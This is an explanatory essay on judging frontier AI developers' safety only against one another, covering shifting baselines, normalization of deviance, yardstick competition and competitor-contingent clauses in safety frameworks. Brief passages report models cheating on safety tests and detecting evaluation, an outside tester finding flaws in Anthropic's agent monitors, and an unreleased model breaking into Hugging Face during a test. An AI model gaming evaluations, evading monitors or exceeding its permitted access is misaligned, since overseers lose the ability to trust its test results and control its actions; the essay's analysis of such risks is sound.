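# Shifting baselines when frontier AI developers are judged only against each other

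## Judging AI developers against each other or against a fixed standard

Outsiders often judge the safety of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by comparing them with one another. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranked first among nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. In the same report, the institute named Anthropic as one of four companies that had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds, and asked it to reverse the change.

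A relative standard compares a developer with other developers, while an absolute standard sets a bar that does not depend on what other developers do. The safest developer is the one that achieves the most protection, which is a relative judgement. A developer is safe enough, in the absolute sense, if it achieves at least as much protection as its own models require. The safest developer is therefore still not safe enough if every developer falls short of what its models require. A developer can also be safe enough without being the safest, and when every developer meets its requirement, this is true even of the one ranked last.

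The two claims also need different evidence. A judge can name the safest developer by looking only at the developers, but to call one safe enough, the judge must also know how dangerous its models are and how much danger is acceptable. No government or scientific body has settled how much is acceptable for the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed only to start developing shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Without an agreed standard, a judge can only compare developers. Comparison also has its own purpose. In its two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that visible, comparable practices put companies under reputational pressure to do better.

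The institute gives its reviewers grading scales "based on absolute performance standards", so Anthropic's overall C+ is an absolute judgement, while its first place is a relative one. News coverage can report the ranking but omit other findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened promises, while the AFP story that NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* opened with Anthropic's top score. The AFP story later reported the industry's poor marks on existential threats but left out the pause promises.

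### Where the term "shifting baseline" comes from

A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves with the thing people use it to measure, so they miss a decline. The biologist Daniel Pauly named the problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that fisheries scientists took the fish stocks of their own early careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started work when stocks were smaller and took those as normal, so each generation saw only the losses that occurred after it started.

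Later research mostly supports him. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 showed older people holding the higher baseline. This count doesn't measure the size of the effect. The studies were of moderate quality, and Soga and Gaston suspected that fisheries researchers who found no age difference had sometimes not published their results.

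A study of sport fishing in Florida is a closer parallel to the problem with rankings. *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (McClenachan, 2009) examined photographs of fish caught by passengers on boats from Key West. After each trip the crew hung the largest fish on a display board, and the passenger who had caught the biggest one customarily won a small pool of money. Between 1956 and 2007 the average weight of the fish on the board fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Bans on catching some of the largest species explain part of the fall, but McClenachan still found a significant decline in size after leaving those species out. The price of a trip did not reflect the loss. Each day's biggest fish still won the prize, but winning did not show whether the fish would have made the board fifty years earlier. McClenachan could measure the decline because the board, which appeared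 in every photograph, had stayed the same height and so served as a fixed standard.

Only some of this applies to AI developers. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew the earlier state, from personal amnesia, in which people misjudge changes within their own lifetimes. The AI industry is too young for generational amnesia, since the first company safety policy of the kind at issue here dates from September 2023. Companies also publish these policies in numbered versions, so outsiders can compare old and new ones without relying on memory.

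The same paper describes a closer parallel. In 2012, a British conservation committee set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years. Its baseline left out historical records of two centuries of losses. Someone who compares this year's AI developers only with each other makes a similar choice, because they use rivals' current conduct as the baseline and leave out what the same companies promised two years earlier.

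The fishery analogy is limited because a fishery has a richer past that can serve as a target, while AI has no safe past to restore. Models have become more capable, so safeguards that were adequate for a 2023 model may be far too weak for a 2026 model. A company's old promises are good evidence of whether it has retreated, but much weaker evidence of what safeguards would be enough now.

### The developers and the documents they publish

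"Frontier" developers are the companies at or near the leading edge of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine developers based on their standing on a public leaderboard of models, their continued investment and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one entry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are part of the American industry. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

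A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will apply at given levels of capability. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and helped originate the idea, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most work similarly. The developer names a capability that would make severe harm more likely. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time named the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it or comes close, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restricts what users can do with the model.

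In a pause commitment, a company promises that if the safeguards are not ready in time, it will stop training or releasing models until they are. Under Meta's framework, as METR quoted it, the company would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (a firm from the United Arab Emirates) and Microsoft. The first four are the companies that the Future of Life Institute named in July 2026 for weakening or withdrawing their promises. METR's survey describes Anthropic's policy before its 2026 revision. It records whether a framework contains a halting condition, not how firmly the condition binds the company, so a company can add exceptions to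 its promise and still be counted.

A company's framework covers its models in general, while a system card, which some developers call a model card, covers one model. The developer publishes the card with the model to describe the safety tests it ran, their results and the safeguards it applied. For most outsiders, the system card is the main evidence of whether a company did what its framework requires.

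### What companies promised at Seoul

Most of these documents trace back, at least in part, to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments brokered the commitments, which are voluntary and which no regulator enforces. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) among the signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

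*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full from AGORA, centres on an absolute standard. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The strongest promise, in the fourth paragraph, is that "in the extreme" the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, and it makes no reference to what rivals were doing.

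Other parts of the text are looser. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so there is no fixed standard until the company sets one. The signatories also promised to implement "current best practices", including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do. This standard is relative because best practice depends on what the better companies currently do. The agreement's scope is also relative. It applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of it when a stronger one appears, even if the older model is as dangerous as before.

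The agreement also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that the companies tell the public and give reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a plain reading a signatory could loosen even that promise and stay within the agreement if it publicly explained the change.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were "doing enough for safety", which means judging each company against a fixed standard. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it. In December 2025, well after the deadline for publishing frameworks, METR's list of companies with frameworks included ten of the sixteen original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral,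 Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on it.

### Commitment, practice and protection

Calling a developer "less safe" can mean that it promises less (a change in commitment), that it does less (a change in practice), or that its measures guard less well against the dangers its models pose (a change in protection). Anthropic provided an example of each in the first months of 2026.

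Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February. In early April, AFP reported, it gave Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software, only to a handful of trusted organisations because of what attackers might do with it. The company was therefore visibly cautious in practice with a dangerous model soon after weakening its commitment about such models.

Protection depends on whether the safeguards work. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Letting an outsider try this was good practice, but the tester found several new vulnerabilities, so the protection was incomplete at least until Anthropic fixed them.

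A fall in commitments, practice or protection therefore does not prove a fall in the other two, and a strong commitment does not prove that anyone is keeping it. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The commitment had not changed by late April 2024, but three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Users and the public may also become less well protected while a company's practice stays the same, for example if it runs the same tests and applies the same filters to a much more capable model.

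A weakened commitment can still do harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, and a company can decide differently about its next model. A promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and good conduct before then is only modest evidence of what the company will do.

Commitments are the easiest for outsiders to observe, because anyone can read them. Outsiders can learn about practice from system cards and third-party reviews, though the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful. Protection is the hardest to observe. The institute's reviewers grade how models perform on safety benchmarks and how well safeguards resist attack, but they cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

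## Why a ranking can stay the same while protection falls

Suppose outsiders gave every AI developer an accurate safety score each year. Even if nobody cheated or made a mistake, a ranking based on those scores could stay the same while every company became less safe, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

Write s_i(t) for the safety level of developer i in year t, and split it into two parts:

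s_i(t) = c(t) + d_i(t)

Here c(t) is a level common to all the developers, and d_i(t) is the part specific to developer i. The split is not unique, since adding 5 to c(t) and subtracting 5 from every d_i(t) leaves each total unchanged. A convenient choice is to let c(t) be the group's average, so that d_i(t) is developer i's distance above or below it.

A ranking depends only on the differences between developers. For any two of them, i and j:

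s_i(t) − s_j(t) = d_i(t) − d_j(t)

If every developer loses 15 points in the same year, the differences between their scores don't change, so the ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if every developer gains 15 points, so companies get no credit in the ranking for progress that the whole industry makes. This is true whether the scores measure what companies promise, what they do or how well their safeguards work.

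### An example with invented numbers

The table shows scores for three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, on a scale from 0 to 100. The right-hand columns rescale these so that the best developer each year scores 100.

| Developer | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Best = 100, year 1 | Best = 100, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Birch | 50 | 40 | 71 | 73 |
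| Cedar | 30 | 20 | 43 | 36 |

All three get worse, and the average falls from 50 to about 38, but the order doesn't change. On the rescaled figures, Alder has 100 in both years, and Birch rises from 71 to 73 even though it lost 10 points. Birch rises because it lost 20% of its level while Alder lost 21%. Someone who followed only the rescaled figures would conclude that Birch was catching up with a leader that had held steady. If all three developers had lost 20%, none of the rescaled figures would have changed.

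The protection gap is the level of safeguards that a developer's models require minus the level in place. Suppose the required level is 60 in year 1 and rises to 90 in year 2 because the models have become more capable. Alder starts 10 points above the required level and ends 35 points below it. Of that 45-point change, 15 points come from Alder's own decline and 30 from the higher requirement. Birch goes from 10 points below to 50 below, and Cedar from 30 below to 70 below. Alder, the top-ranked developer, meets the required level in year 1, but no developer meets it in year 2.

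The leader can also fall short while it improves. If Alder had instead gone from 70 to 80, comparing its old and new safeguards would have shown progress, and its lead over Birch would have doubled from 20 points to 40. But it would still have ended 10 points below the 90 that its models required.

Giving all three developers the same requirement is a simplification, because the requirement depends on what each company's models can do. If Cedar's models were weak enough to require a level of only 25 in year 2, Cedar would be 5 points short and Alder would be 35 points short. Cedar would then have the smallest protection gap even though its safeguards were the weakest.

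Nobody can measure real safety on a single scale like this, but the example shows that a ranking would not reveal this kind of decline. Only real developers' records can show whether they have become less safe.

### Weak newcomers and replaced documents

Adding weak companies to a comparison makes the leader look better even if its conduct stays the same. In year 1, Alder is 20 points above the average. If two new companies join with 10 points each, the average drops from 50 to 34, and Alder is 36 points above it. Birch goes from average to 16 points above average, and Cedar moves from last place to the middle. The order of the original three doesn't change, so the newcomers mislead only people who judge a company by its distance from the average or its place in the field.

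This effect can outweigh a real decline. If the newcomers arrive as Alder, Birch and Cedar fall to 55, 40 and 20, the average is 27. Alder is then 28 points above average, a bigger lead than when it scored 70.

Paying people according to how they compare with others creates a similar problem. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* points out that it gives workers a reason to apply for jobs with "inept co-workers". Although an AI developer can't choose who enters its industry, it can choose which rivals to mention when it describes its record.

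Leaving older documents out of the comparison produces Pauly's shifting baseline. Someone who reads only this year's safety policies finds the equivalent of 55, 40 and 20, and can't tell that the leader was once at 70.

The omission matters more when a promise refers to current conduct, as in the Seoul signatories' promise to follow "current best practices". In the example, best practice is whatever Alder does. A company that stays at 50 is 20 points short of best practice in year 1 but only 5 points short after Alder's fall, so it has come closer to keeping its promise without changing anything.

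### How organisations come to accept a danger

People can also lose sight of the old level even when it is written down, because they have accepted each small step away from it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

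Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F. They warned that cold weather put the O-rings at risk, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the boosters. Managers at the company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

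Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Instead, she found from records in the National Archives that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had followed it consistently. Engineers couldn't observe the seals during a flight, so they worked out what had gone wrong after each return and fixed it. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the seal problem as an acceptable risk.

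Each round went roughly the same way. Engineers found a sign of danger, and NASA formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. The reviewers compared new damage with what they had accepted the time before, so the limit on acceptable damage rose a little each round without anyone deciding how far it should rise in total. Vaughan told Astronomy that this went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

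A run of safe flights or model releases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose skipping a certain test creates a 5% chance of a serious accident with each model release (another invented number). The chance of ten releases without an accident is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so a company with ten clean releases has learned little about whether the test was necessary. If the chance of an accident is 1% per release, a clean run of ten is about 90% likely, so a clean record is even weaker evidence when accidents are rarer.

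NASA kept the habit even after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan worked on the investigation, and the board's report made findings similar to those about Challenger.

Judging an AI company against its own past can also miss a decline if each comparison uses only the most recent past, which was NASA's mistake. If Alder's score falls from 70 to 66, 62, 58 and then 55 over four revisions, no single revision lowers it by more than 4 points. A reviewer has to keep comparing the score with the original 70 to see the 15-point loss.

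Vaughan told Times Higher Education that conduct outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation. Outsiders can therefore notice problems that insiders no longer see, but they lose much of this advantage if they judge each developer against the others and the whole industry has become used to the same deviant conduct.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system will read. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness while it had not yet caused economic harm dramatic enough to make headlines. His post is about the security of AI products, so it is not evidence that developers have come to accept weaker safety commitments in the same way.

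### Why economists recommend comparison

Economists nevertheless have good reasons to judge people and companies by comparison. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the basic problem with a formula much like the one above. A worker's result is x = e + ε, where e is effort, which the employer can't observe, and ε is everything outside the worker's control, such as market conditions or measurement errors. When x is low, the employer can't tell low effort from bad luck.

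If two workers have the same luck, the employer can subtract one result from the other:

x_1 − x_2 = e_1 − e_2

Shared luck cancels out, just as c(t) did in the ranking. This lets the employer reward effort without making workers bear the risk of a bad market. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. Holmström (1982) wrote in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, "Competition per se is worthless." The comparison is useful only when other people's results carry information about the shared conditions.

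In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) made a related proposal, that regulators base each local monopoly's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. If a regulator instead sets the price to cover the company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because lower costs mean a lower price. Under Shleifer's proposal, a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings, and in his model every company cuts them by the amount that is best for society. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, paid hospitals in a similar way.

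The method works because a company can't easily make excuses that a similar company's figures contradict. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two companies, each with cost C_i = β − e_i, where β is the conditions they share and e_i is the company's own effort to save. The regulator observes only the total cost. If one company blames high costs on bad conditions and the other reports good conditions, the regulator can tell that the first company's excuse is false.

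AI developers face common conditions too. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on safety tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. If this makes every developer's tests less reliable in the same year, it would be unfair to mark down one company for it. Comparing developers with each other avoids this, because a loss they all share doesn't change their ranking.

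### Why the argument does not carry over to safety

Relative performance evaluation measures how hard each company tried. The public also needs to know how dangerous the result is, including any danger that comes from bad luck. If all the tests become less reliable through no fault of the developers, every company still knows less about what its models might do.

The argument also assumes that the common factor is outside the companies' control. In Chong and Huet's model, chance sets β before the companies act. Much of what AI developers have in common is instead something they chose. When several of them weaken their promises to pause, as the Future of Life Institute found that four had done by July 2026, the common decline consists of their own decisions. One can split the common part again to show this:

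c(t) = ε(t) + a(t)

ε(t) stands for conditions that no developer controls, and a(t) for choices they all make alike. Comparing developers removes both. An employer who set pay only by comparing workers would make the same mistake if they all slowed down equally, since e_1 − e_2 would not change and nobody would lose pay.

Companies may agree to put less effort into cutting costs. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) show in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* why this can be worthwhile. If all the companies settle on the same cost, the regulator's formula sets the price equal to that cost, however high it is. Their profit margin is the same at every shared cost, so the managers can choose the cost that suits them best.

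The three economists tested this on 132 students in the Netherlands, who ran imaginary companies in pairs for at least 20 rounds. The students could chat anonymously before each round and then chose a cost between 1 and 20. Some pairs played under a rule like Shleifer's, in which each company's price depended on the other's cost. Students acting separately should have chosen 1. In 56% of rounds both chose 12, the shared cost that earned them the most together, and the average price was 9.80.

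Other pairs played under a "best-practice" rule, in which the lowest cost in the industry set the price for everyone. The leader has no reason to improve under this rule, because it sets its own standard. Both students chose 12 in 92% of rounds, and the average price was 11.65, the highest, and so the worst for consumers, under any of the four rules that Dijkstra and colleagues tried. The 92% may not reflect collusion, since their theory predicts that students acting separately would also choose 12. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about safety promises that refer to best practice.

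Collusion was easier for the students than it would be for real companies, because the students could talk freely and faced no fines. Under the rule like Shleifer's, pairs colluded fully in 64% of rounds across the whole experiment and groups of three in 44%, so a larger group of AI developers might find collusion harder still.

Workers sometimes hold back without any formal agreement. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive when pay depended on the worker's own output than when it depended on output relative to others. Under relative pay, each worker's effort lowered the others' pay, and workers took this into account, especially when they worked alongside friends. They did so only when they could monitor one another, which led Bandiera and colleagues to rule out pure altruism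 as the motive.

AI developers are rivals rather than friends, so the size of that effect is weak evidence about them. But they can easily monitor one another because their safety policies are public. Outsiders need these policies to hold companies to their commitments, and developers can also use them to see when a rival has dropped a safeguard.

In *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, Harada and Yamauchi (2014) list three critical problems with Shleifer's model: collusion, the regulator's need for a great deal of information, and the assumption that the companies are alike. AI developers differ in the respect that matters most here, because those with more capable models need stronger safeguards. A judge could adjust for this only by working out what safeguards each company's models require, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

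Holmström's lecture also describes a common factor, the price of oil, that employers shouldn't remove completely from oil executives' pay. Executives don't control the price, but they should respond to it when they decide how much to invest, and pay that ignored it altogether would distort those decisions. Rising AI capabilities are a similar case. A single developer can't stop the whole field from advancing, but it can strengthen its safeguards as its own models improve. A leader well ahead of its rivals can keep first place without doing so.

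### What a ranking can establish, and how to recover the level

If the raters apply the same measure to everyone, a ranking is good evidence of which developer did better at the time. Someone who has to choose one of those developers may need nothing more. The leader's conduct is also evidence of what is feasible. If Alder uses a certain safeguard, Cedar can't easily claim that no company could afford it. Changes in the order are harder to interpret, because Birch can overtake Alder either by improving or by declining more slowly.

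If the raters publish the differences in points as well as the order, measuring one company on a fixed scale in both years is enough to recover every company's level. Suppose Birch fell from 50 to 40 on that scale. Alder's lead over Birch shrank from 20 points to 15, so Alder must have fallen from 70 to 55. Cedar was 20 points behind Birch in both years, so it fell from 30 to 20.

A judge who knows only the ranking learns most by measuring the leader, because no other company has more protection. If Alder leads with a protection level of 55 and every developer's models require 90, then every developer falls short. The judge can conclude this without examining Birch or Cedar, provided their models require as much protection as Alder's.

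A company's own policy from a fixed date can serve as the scale for its commitments, as the display board did in the Key West photographs. People may still disagree about what the policy meant. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one such dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it meant its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) to apply only to a model that could also act on its own over long periods. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. According to Model Republic, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release.

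To calculate the protection gap, a judge must also know what level of safeguards the models need. Finding that level requires testing what the models can do, and Chan's warning applies to those tests too. Evaluators have to infer how a model would behave unobserved from how it behaves when it may be able to detect that it is being observed. If they underestimate what it can do, they will set the required level too low, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

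## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that depend partly on what their rivals do. Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. Under others, the company considers existing models when deciding whether its own new model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. These clauses make an absolute standard partly relative, because a company's obligations at a given level of danger depend on what other companies have done.

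The reasoning behind the clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. To apply this reasoning, a company has to estimate a model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Let R(W) be the total risk in a world W, and R(W + m) the total risk once people in that world also have the model m. The marginal risk of the model is the difference:

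marginal risk = R(W + m) − R(W)

The risk a new model adds depends on which world the company compares it with. In an invented example, an attacker has a 2% chance of success with only a search engine, 10% with the most helpful model already on the market and 11% with the new model. The new model adds 9 percentage points to the risk if the comparison is a world with only search engines, but 1 point if that world already has the older model.

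*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines against which evaluators can compare a model: unaided people, the world at some past date, the same company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed companies' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

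OpenAI's safety policies use both a pre-AI baseline and comparisons with competitors' current models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, uses the pre-AI baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives beginners meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's older, voluntary framework takes account of the models that rivals have now.

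A pre-AI baseline stays where it is, while a post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier model. Suppose companies may release any model that is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If each release uses the whole allowance, the risk after one step is 1.05 times the starting level, and after two steps it is 1.05², or about 1.10 times. After ten steps:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

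If a policy allows each new model to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, and every release uses the full allowance, the riskiest model will be 63% riskier than at the start after ten releases and more than twice as risky after fifteen. Every release will have met the rule. If the 5% limit were measured from a fixed baseline, the second release would already fail. Five companies that each release two such models a year would reach ten releases in one year.

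The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where reviewers compared new damage to the shuttle's seals with damage they had already accepted. But NASA was one organisation with one set of records. With AI models, each increase in risk can come from a different company, so possibly nobody tracks the total. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

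Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A competitor-contingent clause has the opposite effect, because it lets a company with good safeguards use one with weaker safeguards as its reference. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

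### The clauses of five companies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which includes a provision under the heading "Marginal risk". It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements, on certain conditions, if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such provision. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism at the time.

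The clause outlasted several changes at OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a legal framework that had no provision about rivals' safeguards, but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, but didn't mention the clause. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical", the framework's highest danger rating for cyberattacks, and still linked to the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

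Google DeepMind has dropped its broadest provision of this kind and kept narrower ones. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it removed that sentence in September. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead includes a general remark that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. This remark concerns how well safeguards work and doesn't by itself release the company from any commitment.

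The September version nevertheless lets rivals' models affect the decision to release. If a model could seriously help people cause harm, Google DeepMind considers several factors, including what other public models can do and what safeguards they have. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also treat its protection of model weights as adequate if it matches that of similar models.

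Both provisions are still in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the newest version the company listed in July. The company also applied them to a lower tier of danger that it began tracking in this version. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the framework improved overall but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

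Williams and colleagues describe the other three companies' policies as of October 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. Under those policies, existing models affect the earlier decision about whether a new model is dangerous enough to count.

Meta set its thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model reached the critical threshold only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall short of the threshold, because the catastrophe could occur with either. Meta promised to stop development at that threshold, so a rival's equally capable model could mean that Meta didn't have to stop. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

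Microsoft considered how much a model could do beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asked whether a model provided "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. It gave internet search as an example of an existing tool, so its baseline may have been close to what people could do before AI, but the wording could also cover other companies' models.

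An outsider may find it harder to notice when this kind of provision is used than when OpenAI's is, because a company that decides its model is below the threshold never applies the stronger safeguards. There is then no earlier level to compare with the current one, as there is when a company lowers its safeguards.

### What OpenAI must do before it lowers its safeguards

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed of the five. It applies when another frontier developer has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" this, but the framework doesn't define "rigorous", and the clause doesn't require an outside body to agree. The words "develop or release" also cover models a rival hasn't released, which OpenAI would have even less chance of testing.

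OpenAI may then change its safeguards only in the capability area concerned. For example, a rival's poor protection against biological weapons wouldn't justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. The clause would be much more dangerous without this limit.

OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The clause gives no figure for a meaningful increase. OpenAI would also measure the increase from the level of risk after the rival had acted, which would already be higher.

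OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change. This condition is probably the most useful to outsiders, because they could see the decline as it happened and compare the new requirements with the old. But it may not cover every case. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak protection could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and the duty to acknowledge a change would not apply.

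Finally, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to validate this claim. The promise is purely relative. Suppose the imaginary developers Alder, Birch and Cedar have equally capable models and safeguards at levels 8, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that Alder and Birch have both adopted OpenAI's clause. Cedar's release allows the other two to fall to just above 3:

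| Developer | Before | After | Still more protective than Cedar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Birch | 6 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | – |

The ranking is unchanged and both companies have kept the promise, but Alder has given up 60% of its protection. If the models require a level of 7, Alder used to meet it and now no developer does. If Cedar later drops to 1, Alder and Birch may lower their levels again in response.

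The promise does prevent one kind of race. If companies were free to match or undercut each other, every cut could justify another until no safeguards were left. Under OpenAI's wording, Cedar, the least careful developer, can't use the clause to cut its own safeguards, because Alder and Birch still have stronger ones. Their safeguards can therefore fall only to just above Cedar's, unless Cedar cuts its own for some other reason. Only the condition about overall risk could stop the decline earlier, and OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met.

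### What a company would have to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues break the decision to lower safeguards into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. According to the brief, the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would carry out any of these steps.

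Companies struggle with capability tests even on their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports a more serious case in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

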